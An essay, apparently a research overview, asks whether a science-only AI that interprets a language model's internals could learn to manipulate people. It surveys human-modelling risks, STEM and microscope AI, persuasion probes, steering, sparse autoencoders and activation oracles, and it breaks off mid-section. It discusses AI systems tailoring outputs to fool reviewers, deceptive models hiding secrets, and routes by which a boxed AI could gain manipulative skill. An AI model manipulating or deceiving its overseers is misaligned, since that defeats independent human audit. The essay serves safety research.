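# Whether Knowledge Extracted from Another Model's Internals Confers the Ability to Manipulate Humans

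## The proposal for an AI that does science without knowing about people

A science-only AI is a proposed system, not yet built, that would learn science, engineering and mathematics but as little as possible about people. Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep advanced AI from doing harm, also call it STEM AI. They hope that a system with no idea how people think could not deceive or persuade anyone.

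The proposal runs into difficulty if operators ask the AI to explain how a language model works. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from vast amounts of human writing, which is full of flattery, lies and sales talk as well as honest argument. A science-only AI that studied a language model's internals would probably find representations of all these things, and so gain, in numerical form, some of the knowledge its designers had kept from it. It is unclear whether it could use that knowledge to manipulate people, that is, to change their beliefs or actions by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning.

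There are good reasons to want such an AI's help in understanding language models. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) reports that the people who build large language models do not understand how they work. The inside of a language model also appears to be a mathematical object, so studying it seems suitable for a system that knows mathematics and little else.

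### Language models, activations and features

Given some text, a language model computes how likely each possible next word is. *Hostages* (2026) points out that some of the mathematics is elementary. The model turns words into vectors (lists of numbers) and passes them through a neural network, a long composition of linear and nonlinear functions. Training adjusts the numbers inside those functions in small steps, each making the predictions slightly more accurate.

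The functions are arranged in layers, and at each layer the network computes an intermediate version of its input. This is another list of numbers, often thousands of entries long, called the model's activations. In *Visualizing Representations* (2015), Chris Olah, a researcher in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), explained that activations are worth studying because each layer transforms the data so that the distinctions that matter for the task are easier to draw. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, for example, the ten digits are mixed together in the raw pixels but much further apart after a single layer.

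Directions in this space of numbers can carry meaning. Olah's example comes from word vectors, where

$$v(\text{woman}) - v(\text{man}) \approx v(\text{queen}) - v(\text{king}).$$

The difference between two word vectors is itself a vector, and here it points roughly from male to female. A feature is a direction or pattern of this sort that tracks some property of the input or output. In the simplest case, if $h$ is the activation for a piece of text and $d$ is the direction, the sum of products $h \cdot d = \sum_i h_i d_i$ measures how strongly the feature is present. For a flattery feature, this number would be high when the text flatters somebody and low otherwise. A feature for French or for prime numbers would have the same form, so you couldn't tell from the arithmetic that the flattery feature is about people.

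### The case for ignorance

The argument for keeping an AI ignorant of people comes from Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). A human model here is any learned representation that predicts what people think, feel, approve of or do. Kumar and Garrabrant's example is an accurate predictor of whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. They worry that a system with such a predictor will fit its work to what people approve of, which can differ from what they would want on reflection.

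Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of an advanced AI that is asked to design mass transit for a new city. Its operators run it in a sandbox, a closed test environment, first on invented city data and then on stranger data. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant say that whether the operators should go ahead and build depends heavily on whether the system models humans. If it does not, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. But a system that models humans may produce a design that looks good partly because it fits the reviewers' habits of judgement, and the reviewers have only those same habits to check it with.

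As an invented example, suppose that one design in five is good, and that reviewers approve 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. The chance that an approved design is good is then $0.18/(0.18+0.08)$, about 69%. If the system learns what reviewers like, so that 60% of its bad designs get through, that chance falls to $0.18/(0.18+0.48)$, about 27%. Approval becomes much weaker evidence that a design is good, even though the designs are no worse on average.

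The reviewers have lost what Kumar and Garrabrant call an independent audit. An audit is more independent when the system's outputs share less information with the process that checks them, and modelling humans increases that shared information. They compare a system that models humans to a student who prepares from past test papers instead of the material, so that as the score rises it becomes weaker evidence of what the student knows. The argument applies even if the system has no intention to deceive. They concede that keeping the system ignorant of people does not remove the problem entirely, because developers who discard every system whose flaws they notice will tend to end up with one whose flaws they miss. They expect that pressure to be weaker because it acts between versions of a system, not within the system's own search for an answer.

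Manipulation enters as an extension of the same reasoning. Hiding an activity from people, breaking into their systems or misleading them outright all become easier with a good psychological model, which helps to predict what mistakes people will make and how they will respond. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore hold that human modelling lies "very close to human manipulation in design space". They mean that a modest error in building a system of accurate human models could yield one that turns those models against people. (Garrabrant later developed this idea of closeness in a dialogue with the researcher Rohin Shah, which Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*.)

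They do not claim that any of this is decisive, and they acknowledge that real ignorance would be hard to achieve. A transit system exists for people to ride, so an AI could learn something about people from the task itself, and even an abstract puzzle contains traces of its designer. Writers on mathematical AI reach a similar view. *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025) describes current generative models as products of human data and treats a system that learns only from the axioms and inference rules of set theory as a future possibility. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) considers communities of artificial mathematicians isolated from people and concludes that they probably could not escape human frameworks entirely. A science-only AI would thus be ignorant of people only to some degree, and the strength of the case for its safety depends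 on that degree.

### STEM AI and microscope AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes STEM AI, a design meant to keep a system ignorant of people. The system trains only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and its developers use transparency tools (methods for inspecting a network's internals) to check that it is not modelling anything outside those problems. Hubinger suggests that it would be far less able to trick people than a system with complex models of human behaviour. It could still be very valuable, because it could work on problems such as protein folding and nanotechnology.

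Hubinger sees two weaknesses relevant to this question. First, a system that considers only its sandbox might create other models that consider things outside it, so a guarantee about the first system does not automatically extend to the models it creates. Second, he writes that STEM AI is the only one of his eleven proposals that cannot do alignment work, the research that aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, because its guarantee comes from its not thinking about humans "in any way, including aligning AIs with them". He worries that a STEM AI could give the world technology that makes powerful AI easier to build without making it safer.

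Olah proposed microscope AI, which Hubinger also reviews. Developers train a network purely to predict some body of data, check that it is not pursuing goals of its own, and then look inside it to find out what it has learned. People use that knowledge to make their own decisions. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which Hubinger presents as his own interpretation of Olah's thinking, uses Google Translate as an example. A microscope user would want all the linguistic knowledge that the translation network holds implicitly, whereas an ordinary user wants its translations. According to the same account, Olah doubts that microscopes could compete commercially with systems that act for themselves.

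The proposal rests on a claim Olah had made in 2015, when he compared a neural network to a telescope. An astronomer can learn about the telescope by looking through it, but the greater benefit is learning about the stars. Likewise, he argued, "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on". As an example, he used word vectors derived from Wikipedia to find the words furthest in the direction from "girl" to "woman". They tended to concern power, importance, politics and tradition. In the direction from "woman" to "man", he found words about the military, leadership and sport. He interpreted these results as a reflection of the culture that produced the text.

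The two proposals already conflict in that example. If Olah is right, an interpreter that comes to understand a language model also comes to understand human writing, which is largely about people. Anthropic, the AI company, illustrates this on its Alignment Science Blog with a short story in which Linda asks her friend David for a reference and he writes a lukewarm one to protect his own ambitions. To continue such a story well, a model has to represent what each character believes and wants. Some linguists and cognitive scientists hope to learn about human language and cognition by studying language models, and *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) expresses that hope. A science-only AI doing the same research would be studying models of humans, the one subject its safety requires it to avoid.

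Hubinger concludes that STEM AI cannot do alignment work, which under most descriptions includes explaining a language model. His argument shows that such work would remove the guarantee that the system is harmless, but the system could still be harmless without that guarantee. He leaves open how much ability to manipulate people, if any, the interpreter would gain, and an operator who badly wants the explanation will need to know that.

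*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similarly named "Scientist AI" that models human beings, including deceptive ones, and is meant to be safe because it has no goals. Its design does not require ignorance about people, so nothing it learned from a language model's internals would breach it. The problem discussed here arises for systems whose safety depends on what they do not know.

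### The argument for uplift

Uplift is how much better a system performs with some piece of knowledge or some tool than without it. The source model is the language model under study. The argument that studying the source model would give a science-only AI uplift in manipulation has four premises.

1. The source model encodes manipulation: its internals carry information about how people flatter, deceive and persuade one another, and about what works.
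2. Extraction recovers that information in some form.
3. The interpreter can use what it recovers to choose words or actions that would change what people believe or do.
4. The interpreter can reach people.

The conclusion follows only if all four hold, so a safety argument needs to show only that one of them reliably fails.

Few researchers would dispute that language models encode something about manipulation. Bengio and colleagues list persuasion and deception among the capabilities that an AI could learn from human behaviour. It is less clear whether models encode what works on real people. A model that predicts text needs to capture how persuasion goes in writing, and in fiction a seducer often succeeds because the plot requires it. How closely persuasion in text matches the behaviour of real listeners is an empirical question.

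A more awkward objection to extraction is that a reader may need to have a concept already in order to find it. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) recalls an experiment in which researchers trained a small network on modular arithmetic and worked out how it computed its answers, which they could do only because they recognised Fourier structure (the decomposition of a signal into waves). A science-only AI would recognise Fourier structure too, but it would not be familiar with flattery in the same way. It might record a direction that becomes active in certain sentences without ever learning what those sentences have in common. However, a capable scientist can form new concepts from data, and the source model supplies a great deal of data. Extraction is difficult even for human interpreters, who start with the concepts. *The Story So Far*, an account of the field on the blog Astral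 Codex Ten, notes that different teams mapping the same AI reported different results.

Even if the interpreter recovers a correct description of how flattery works, the objection to the third premise is that this knowledge is descriptive, whereas manipulating somebody takes procedural knowledge, which shows itself in performance. A system could report accurately which features accompany a successful lie and still lie badly. Its original training offers no lasting protection, though. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) observes that a model cannot generate information that developers filtered out of its training data unless later training or supplied context puts it back. An interpreter's own findings are supplied context, so if they are in a usable form, they largely undo the filtering.

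Even if operators keep the interpreter in a sandbox with nobody to talk to, people will read the explanation it is meant to produce, so sandboxing doesn't refute the last premise. The interpreter's readers are the researchers who must decide whether its account of the source model is right, so they are in the same position as the reviewers in the transit example. A better objection is that a report gives its author very little influence over its readers. A manipulator usually learns from how its target responds, and a one-way report provides no response.

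No experiment appears to have tested the argument as a whole. A direct test would need an interpreter that learned nothing about people in training. Experimenters would measure how well it persuades people, let it study a source model, and measure again. They would also have a second copy study a network trained on, say, protein sequences, to check that any gain came from the human content and not from practice at studying models.

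The closest published work is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which made language models ignorant of selected material by filtering their training data. Its stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage, so the models were still trained on a great deal of ordinary human text. A filter meant to remove everything that reveals how people think would have to remove most of what people have written. *Deep Ignorance* also did not have its models interpret another network.

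The evidence on uplift is therefore indirect. It comes from interpreters that already had a concept of flattery and from persuasive systems trained on billions of words of human text. A science-only AI would have neither advantage, so these systems' successes probably overstate what it could do.

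## What can be read out of a language model about manipulation

A researcher who looks inside a language model can get anything from a single number to a paragraph of English, depending on the method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods by where they start. In concept-based work, the researcher starts with a concept, such as deception, and searches the network for whatever corresponds to it. In reverse engineering, the researcher takes the network apart and then tries to work out what each part does.

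A science-only AI has no concept of flattery or deceit to start from, so reverse engineering suits it better. Sharkey and colleagues think human researchers also need reverse engineering, because networks may represent things in ways no person would think to look for.

### Probes

To train a probe, researchers need activations from a set of texts and a label for each text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

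$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where $h$ is the activation, $W$ is a table of weights with one row for each possible label, and $b$ holds one constant per label. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ until the correct labels get high probabilities, and leaves the language model itself unchanged. For a new text, the probe returns one probability per label and nothing else.

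The most relevant probes come from Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?* They had GPT-4o write conversations in which one speaker tries to persuade another, about 100 for each label, and ran them through Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. They trained one probe on the resulting activations to predict whether the persuasion worked, another to distinguish appeals to logic, emotion and credibility, and five more to rate the listener high or low on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

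Jaipersaud and colleagues tested the probes on two collections of conversations. DailyPersuasion contains exchanges between GPT-powered agents, labeled by GPT-4. In PersuasionforGood, people tried to persuade one another to donate to charity, and the label records whether the listener decided to donate. Both had few failed attempts, so they had GPT-4.1 write more. This is a weakness in the charity data, because a probe might partly be distinguishing human conversations from generated ones.

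On DailyPersuasion, the persuasion probe correctly classified 91% of individual turns and 95% of whole conversations. The 95% is weaker evidence of the probe's accuracy because most of those conversations end in successful persuasion. Another probe, trained on single turns without their context, predicted "persuaded" so often that it classified only 68% of turns correctly, but it still scored 97% on whole conversations.

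The probe was better at showing when persuasion happened. In the charity conversations, which last about 20 turns, it separated donors from refusers best at turns 8, 10 and 12, where listeners usually announce their decision. Later turns made it less accurate. The generated conversations typically last about 10 turns, and the decision nearly always came in the last one or two. They tend to stop once the listener has decided, whereas people in the charity conversations went on to discuss practical details and say goodbye.

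Strategy and personality were harder to identify. According to the probe, persuaders in the charity conversations relied mostly on credibility, which agrees with earlier analysis of the same data. But GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed only weakly about which strategy each turn used, so there were no reliable labels to test the probe against. No method predicted personality best across all five traits.

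By the probes' estimates, emotional appeals tended to occur with extraverted listeners in both datasets. In the charity data, the researchers calculated this correlation only from conversations that ended in a donation. With no failed attempts for comparison, it cannot show that emotional appeals work better on extraverts, which is what a manipulator would need to know. Jaipersaud and colleagues also advise caution about the result, because extraversion is hard to judge from text.

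A probe's mistakes give some idea of what it has learned. In one charity conversation, the probe's estimated chance of success dropped sharply when the listener refused, then rose again when the two speakers wished each other a nice day at the end. The probe was apparently tracking friendliness as well as agreement. A human reading the transcript would notice this immediately, but a science-only AI would see only that the estimate fell and then rose.

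The system would also need labels. A donation is at least recorded, and the system could learn to predict it without knowing what charity is. But somebody would have to supply the records, which are human data from outside the source model.

### Persona vectors and steering

Researchers can also find a direction by subtraction. They average the activations over a set of texts that show some trait, $D^+$, and subtract the average over a set that does not, $D^-$:

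$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x).$$

To steer the model, they add this direction to its activations while it writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value suppresses the trait. A direction is more informative than a probe's score because researchers can use it to test whether changing something inside the model changes what the model writes.

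Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2025, automate the procedure for traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree too readily. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. *PERSONA* (2026) describes a pipeline of this kind, in which a language model turns the description into opposing instructions, test questions and a scoring rubric. The source model then answers the questions under both sets of instructions, and the vector is the difference between its average activations under each set.

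*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adapts the method to models that only continue text, and its materials illustrate how much the description of a trait has to supply. Extraction uses five pairs of instructions and twenty questions for each trait. One instruction for the trait "evil" describes a man called Alex, who speaks with quiet malice and takes satisfaction in other people's pain.

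The vectors do change behaviour. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested vectors for 53 traits in two open models and found some of the largest effects on sycophancy, hyperbole and hallucination (making things up). The method failed for "evil" in one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, because the model refused to write the examples that the method averages. A vector taken from a modified copy of that model worked.

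The pipeline requires a description in ordinary language, which a human researcher can easily write. A science-only AI could not write one for sycophancy, and if its operators wrote one, they would be telling it what sycophancy is. The pipeline also requires a language model to write the prompts and another to judge the answers. *PERSONA* reports that compact open-source models write the prompts well enough, but all of these models learned from human text.

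### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is the best fit for a reader without human concepts, because it needs no labels and no descriptions. Its input is a large collection of activations. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the standard form:

$$z = \sigma(hW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first step turns the activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$, in which the function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. The second step rebuilds the activation from the entries that remain. Training minimises

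$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0,$$

where the first term measures the error in the rebuilt activation and the second counts the non-zero entries. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much each extra entry costs. Every position in $z$ is a feature, and the matching row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction, which researchers can use for steering in the same way as a persona vector.

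In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with up to about 34 million features on the model. The features they reported included ones for sycophantic praise, deception and the pursuit of power. They warned against inferring too much from these features, since a model can represent lies without being inclined to tell them.

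Nobody can inspect millions of features by hand, so a second language model labels them. It reads the passages on which a feature is most active, writes a short description, and uses that description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. The label is scored on how accurate the predictions are. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that such a label depends entirely on where the feature is active. It may not describe how the feature affects the model's output.

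In a replication of Anthropic's approach on Llama 3.1 with public sparse autoencoders, one feature labelled as mentions of coffee matched its label. It responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", also responded to "coffin". Suppressing it made the model use words like "casket" instead of "coffin" when finishing a sentence about a funeral. A feature whose label mentioned exposure to hazards also responded to the exposure of a photograph.

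Ronge and colleagues chose these cases as warnings and did not estimate how common they are. People catch such errors easily because they know that coffee and coffins share little besides some letters. But a science-only AI that had encountered "flatter" only in comparisons of curves and surfaces could easily miss that a feature mixed the word's two meanings.

A label can also correctly describe the contexts in which a feature is active and still be wrong about the feature's effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in a small Qwen model that was most active when the model disclaimed being human. The model produced such disclaimers on 87.5% of questions about its identity. When the feature was turned up to a medium strength, the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher, and at full strength the disclaimers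 disappeared. If the feature simply caused disclaimers, turning it up should have kept the rate high. The result is somewhat messy, because only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent. The change was cleaner in a Gemma model, where pushing a similar feature in the negative direction replaced the disclaimer with a voice that spoke as "we".

Jørgensen and Hansen are more optimistic. They matched features to the topic tags on users' posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and found that many of these features did steer the model towards the tagged topic. Asking the model to write about the topic still worked better. Their result suggests that careless labelling is part of the problem, and that good labels can describe how a feature affects the model's output. But the improvement depended on tags written by people, which an interpreter without human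 concepts could not produce.

A science-only AI could, however, run the steering experiments itself. It could amplify one feature at a time, record how the output changed and group features by their effects, without needing English labels. It might learn a great deal this way about which kinds of text lead to which other kinds.

### A flattery feature

Suppose that the interpreter finds a feature that is active on sentences such as "What a brilliant question" and "Nobody else could have done this so well". An automatic labeller calls it "flattering praise", and let us assume that the label is right. The feature then estimates

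$$P(\text{flattery is present} \mid \text{text}).$$

A manipulator needs a different quantity, the difference that flattery makes to a listener:

$$P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{flattery}) - P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{no flattery}).$$

Suppose two societies pay compliments in the same words. In one, flattery raises the share of people who agree to a request from 40% to 60%. In the other, people distrust compliments, and flattery lowers the share from 40% to 20%. A flattery feature could be active on the same sentences in both, so an interpreter that had only this feature could not tell which society it was dealing with or whether flattery would help.

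The feature may not be the best tool for making the model flatter someone. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of collecting the activations used to build a steering vector. The target behaviours included flattering, happy and emoji-heavy styles, refusals, and mentions of ordinary things such as cats. Vectors built from answers that showed the target behaviour succeeded only about 20% of the time. Vectors read from the last position of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, before the model had written anything, succeeded about 48% of the time. These averages cover all the targets, not just flattery. They suggest that the state that represents flattery already in the text differs from the state that leads the model to produce it.

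Information about listeners may well exist elsewhere in the source model. To continue a story in which one character compliments another, the model has to predict the reply, and replies would be colder in the distrustful society. The interpreter would have to work out how the flattery feature affects the features that shape the next speaker's words.

### Circuits

A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they influence one another. To find one, researchers suppress or amplify a feature and measure the effect on the other features and on the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, treats this as the test of an explanation, because altering a feature or circuit that really is a cause should change the model's behaviour predictably. The review also warns that steering is fragile, and that a vector which improves one behaviour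 may activate an unintended feature elsewhere.

In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) come close to finding a circuit for flattery. They looked for features that respond when a text has an addressee, by comparing texts that differed only in a cue such as a conversational instruction or a first-person "I", and then steered with those features. In one test, they used posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and scored how readily the model validated the writer's feelings. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chatbot, amplifying one addressee feature raised the score from 0.50 to 0.81, and steering with its opposite lowered it to 0.41. In the version of Gemma trained only to continue text, the score stayed near 0.04 throughout.

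Switching off the addressee feature in the chatbot version of Llama cut the activity of a separate sycophancy feature almost to nothing. In Gemma's chatbot version, sycophancy activity fell by about 74% on the forum posts but rose slightly on exam questions, so the link between the two features depends on the task.

This circuit describes when a chatbot flatters, but it gives no direct information about whether people like it. In post-training, developers adjust a chatbot towards answers that human raters prefer, and earlier research that Sun and colleagues cite traces sycophancy partly to those preferences. An interpreter that compared a model before and after post-training could therefore infer that something had rewarded agreement with the user. If it also knew that people had supplied the ratings, it would have learned that people, on average, prefer answers that agree with them, which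 is a crude generalization but one a flatterer could use.

### Reports in English

Extraction is most informative when it produces a written answer. An activation oracle is a language model trained further to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built theirs from the models they wanted to study. They put placeholder symbols before a question, scaled the activations under study to match the magnitude of the oracle's own at those positions, and added them there. This is the same operation as steering, with the strength fixed. They trained the oracle on about a million examples, in which it described a model's instructions, answered yes-or-no questions about a text or predicted the neighbouring words.

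In one test, models had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Another test used models that had learned a user's gender and would deny knowing it. Karvonen and colleagues also cite Choi and colleagues, who had earlier trained a similar decoder to describe what a model believes about its user. Such a decoder directly reads out the model's representation of a person, which a probe score or an unlabelled direction does not do.

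Activation oracles are unreliable, however. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) lists vague answers and invented details among their faults. Improved training raised the score on the paper's own benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, on a scale that corrects for guessing, but the oracles still made things up frequently. When asked whether a piece of reasoning was sycophantic, the original oracle was right only half the time, because it nearly always answered "No". How strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" was more informative. Given one sycophantic and one ordinary example, it favoured "Yes" more for the sycophantic one about 83% of the time.

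When Bauer and colleagues asked for a secret word ten times and kept only the answers on which at least eight attempts agreed, accuracy rose from 47% to 94%, but they got an answer in only a fifth of cases. They expect more from natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026. These turn an activation into text and then try to rebuild the activation from that text alone, so the text has to contain the information needed to rebuild it.

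A more important fault here is that an oracle may use an activation to work out roughly what the original text was, and then answer from that text as any chatbot would. Its answer then draws on its own knowledge of people as well as on the activation. For a human auditor, this only makes the oracle hard to evaluate, but it could give a science-only AI knowledge that the AI is meant to lack. An interpreter that could read the answers could ask why a character gave in to a request and get an explanation from a system that had read millions of such stories. Operators who gave it an activation oracle would remove most of its ignorance of people at once, whatever the activations contained.

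If the interpreter could not understand English about people, the report would be one more string of symbols to decode.

### Whether structure is enough

All of these methods can show how things inside a language model relate to one another. The grounding problem is whether a reader with no experience of people could work out what those relations are about. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that such a reader could not.

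Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and able to talk through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and after listening for a long time it can predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has built, the octopus can reply that it is a great idea, because B used to say such things. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus fails because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller conclude that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

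Language models have since weakened the example. A current chatbot has learned from many texts about bears and sticks, and it can offer sensible suggestions. The chatbot's defenders take this as a sign that enough text carries a lot of meaning. Bender and Koller could answer that a chatbot can give good replies without understanding them.

The story is less reassuring about manipulation than about understanding. Before the bear arrives, the octopus has deceived A about whom she is talking to and praised her invention without knowing what a catapult is. It could do this because it had heard how A and B respond to each other. A science-only interpreter is one step further away, like someone examining the octopus's brain without ever having listened to the cable. It could still recover the patterns in A and B's conversation if the brain holds them in a readable form.

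Some evidence suggests that the relations between vectors can, on their own, reveal much of what the vectors represent. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues studied embeddings, which are vectors that each summarise a whole text. Different embedding models give the same text quite different vectors. Jha and colleagues trained a translator between two such models without any examples of the same text in both. They trained it to produce vectors that a second network could not distinguish from real ones, and to recover the original vector after translating it there and back. The translated vectors were close to the correct ones, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.92, where 1 means the same direction. They were accurate enough to reveal private information about the original documents.

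Two systems' representations can be matched using only the pattern of distances among them, which is a real difficulty for the view that unpaired symbols reveal nothing. But both systems had learned from human text, and the method works because they had learned similar patterns. A science-only AI's representations might line up with the source model's on chemistry, arithmetic and engineering, but it would have nothing to match the region for flattery. The interpreter could find out that this region lies close to requests and far from boiling points, but not what it represents.

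How much is missing depends on which sciences the AI has studied. Biology includes harmless insects that look like wasps, and birds that give false alarm calls to scare rivals away from food. Game theory covers signals that one player sends to make another choose badly. An AI that knew these subjects would already have a non-human concept of deception and could notice that parts of the source model have the same structure. One that knew only physics and pure mathematics would have much less to compare with the source model. Alignment without paired examples therefore helps an AI with no human concepts only where its other knowledge includes something similar. Designers who want to keep the AI from recognising deception this way would have to consider leaving out animal behaviour and game theory as well as psychology.

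## Whether a description of a skill gives the skill

The interpreter may still be unable to flatter anyone, even if it overcomes these difficulties and correctly describes which remarks flatter, what usually comes before them and how characters in stories tend to respond. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether knowing facts can amount to having a skill. More recent experiments with language models and a chess program bear on the question.

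### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something is a different kind of knowledge from knowing that something is so. He held that knowing how is an ability, a set of dispositions to act in certain ways, whereas knowing that relates a thinker to a true statement. He was attacking the view that a skill consists of knowledge of facts, which he called the "intellectualist legend". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, most philosophers accepted his distinction for a long time, and psychologists and neuroscientists have used it too.

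He starts his best-known argument by supposing that the legend is true and that people have to call a fact to mind before they can use it. A chess player who attacks well would first have to think of some fact, for example that a king with no pawns in front of it is weak. But a player can do well or badly at thinking of the right fact at the right moment. On the intellectualist view, doing this well must therefore depend on first calling a second fact to mind, which must depend on a third, and so on without end, so nobody could ever make a move.

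Ryle made a similar point about logic, with an example adapted from Lewis Carroll. A student understands an argument's premises and conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another premise, that if the first premises are true then so is the conclusion. The student accepts this too and still does not see that the conclusion follows. In Ryle's words, "Knowing a rule is knowing how," and the student lacks the ability to draw the inference, so more premises would not help.

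A science-only AI could end up in the student's position. Suppose it extracts the rule that people respond well to praise for things they are unsure about. To apply the rule, it has to work out what a particular person is unsure about and whether this is a good moment for praise. It could look for rules for those judgments too, but then it would have to apply those rules. If Ryle is right, at some point it must be able to apply a rule without relying on another one, and extracting more knowledge won't give it that ability.

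### Stanley and Williamson's reply

In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) argue that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. They think the regress depends on the false assumption that everything a person does draws on know-how. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses a skill, but a clumsy person who falls over does not. If only intentional actions draw on know-how, the regress stops as soon as somebody uses a fact without intending to think about it, as people often do. A driver who knows that the light is red brakes without first deciding to think about that fact.

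Some later defenders of Ryle reply that unintentional acts can also be intelligent, such as remembering to check the blind spot when reversing a car, and that these acts must draw on know-how too. The regress argument leaves the dispute unsettled, because intellectualists have an answer to this reply and also argue that if using a fact always takes know-how, using know-how should take further know-how, which would give Ryle a regress of his own.

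A simpler objection is more relevant to AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a learner whose swimming instructor points to a swimmer and says that this is a way the learner could swim too. The learner correctly believes this but would still drown in the pool. In a variant, Mary is a skilled swimmer who forgets how she does it, though her body is unchanged. She watches a recording of herself swimming the day before and learns that this is how she is able to swim, but she would also drown.

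Mary's case resembles that of an interpreter that is physically able to print any English sentence, including every flattering remark anyone has ever made. If it read a transcript of a successful flatterer and learned that this is a way it could flatter people, it would know something true but still might not know what to say to the next person.

Intellectualists usually respond that the learner knows the right fact in the wrong way. To know how to swim, a person must represent a way of swimming "practically" and not just by watching it. Critics have called this obscure, and some suspect that it assumes the know-how it is meant to explain. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese makes it more precise by comparing a practical representation to a computer program, which breaks a task into operations that the machine can already carry out and gives ways of combining them. For example, a machine can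 find the greatest common divisor of two numbers by following the instruction to keep subtracting the smaller from the larger until the two are equal, but only if it can already compare and subtract.

Pavese's version predicts that a description of flattery will give the interpreter that skill if it breaks the task into steps the interpreter can already perform. "Begin with a compliment" might be such a step, but "stop when the listener becomes suspicious" would be one only if the interpreter can tell when a listener is suspicious.

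Ryle would agree that a description is no use to a system that cannot carry out its steps. He would expect less from a description even when the system can carry them out, because he thought people acquire skills gradually, through training: "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated". Intellectualists can allow that a system with the necessary abilities sometimes gains a new skill all at once when it learns the right fact. Experiments can test whether a system gains a skill this way or only gradually, through training.

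The philosophical dispute is still open. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, describes Stanley and Williamson's account as highly contested, and Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, argues that they give no reason to take it seriously. A safety case does not depend on resolving the dispute, because it concerns what a system can do, whatever kind of knowledge lies behind it. Someone can know how to do something without being able to do it. A ski instructor, for example, may know how to perform a jump that she can no longer do herself. She can still coach someone else through it, so an interpreter that knew how to manipulate people but was unable to do it could pass the knowledge to a person or system that was able.

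### Language models that learn a behaviour from its description

Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested whether a language model can act on a description when it has never seen an example. They invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. For example, Pangolin answers questions in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and Albatross answers incorrectly. They fine-tuned existing models, training them a little further on descriptions of these chatbots. They then gave each model a question and a chatbot's name and checked whether it answered as that chatbot would. The prompt did not mention the task, and the model had to answer without first reasoning in writing.

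In the first version, the training data contained 300 copies of a single description of each chatbot. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, answered correctly at most 6% of the time. It had scored 2% before fine-tuning, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the scoring of one task.

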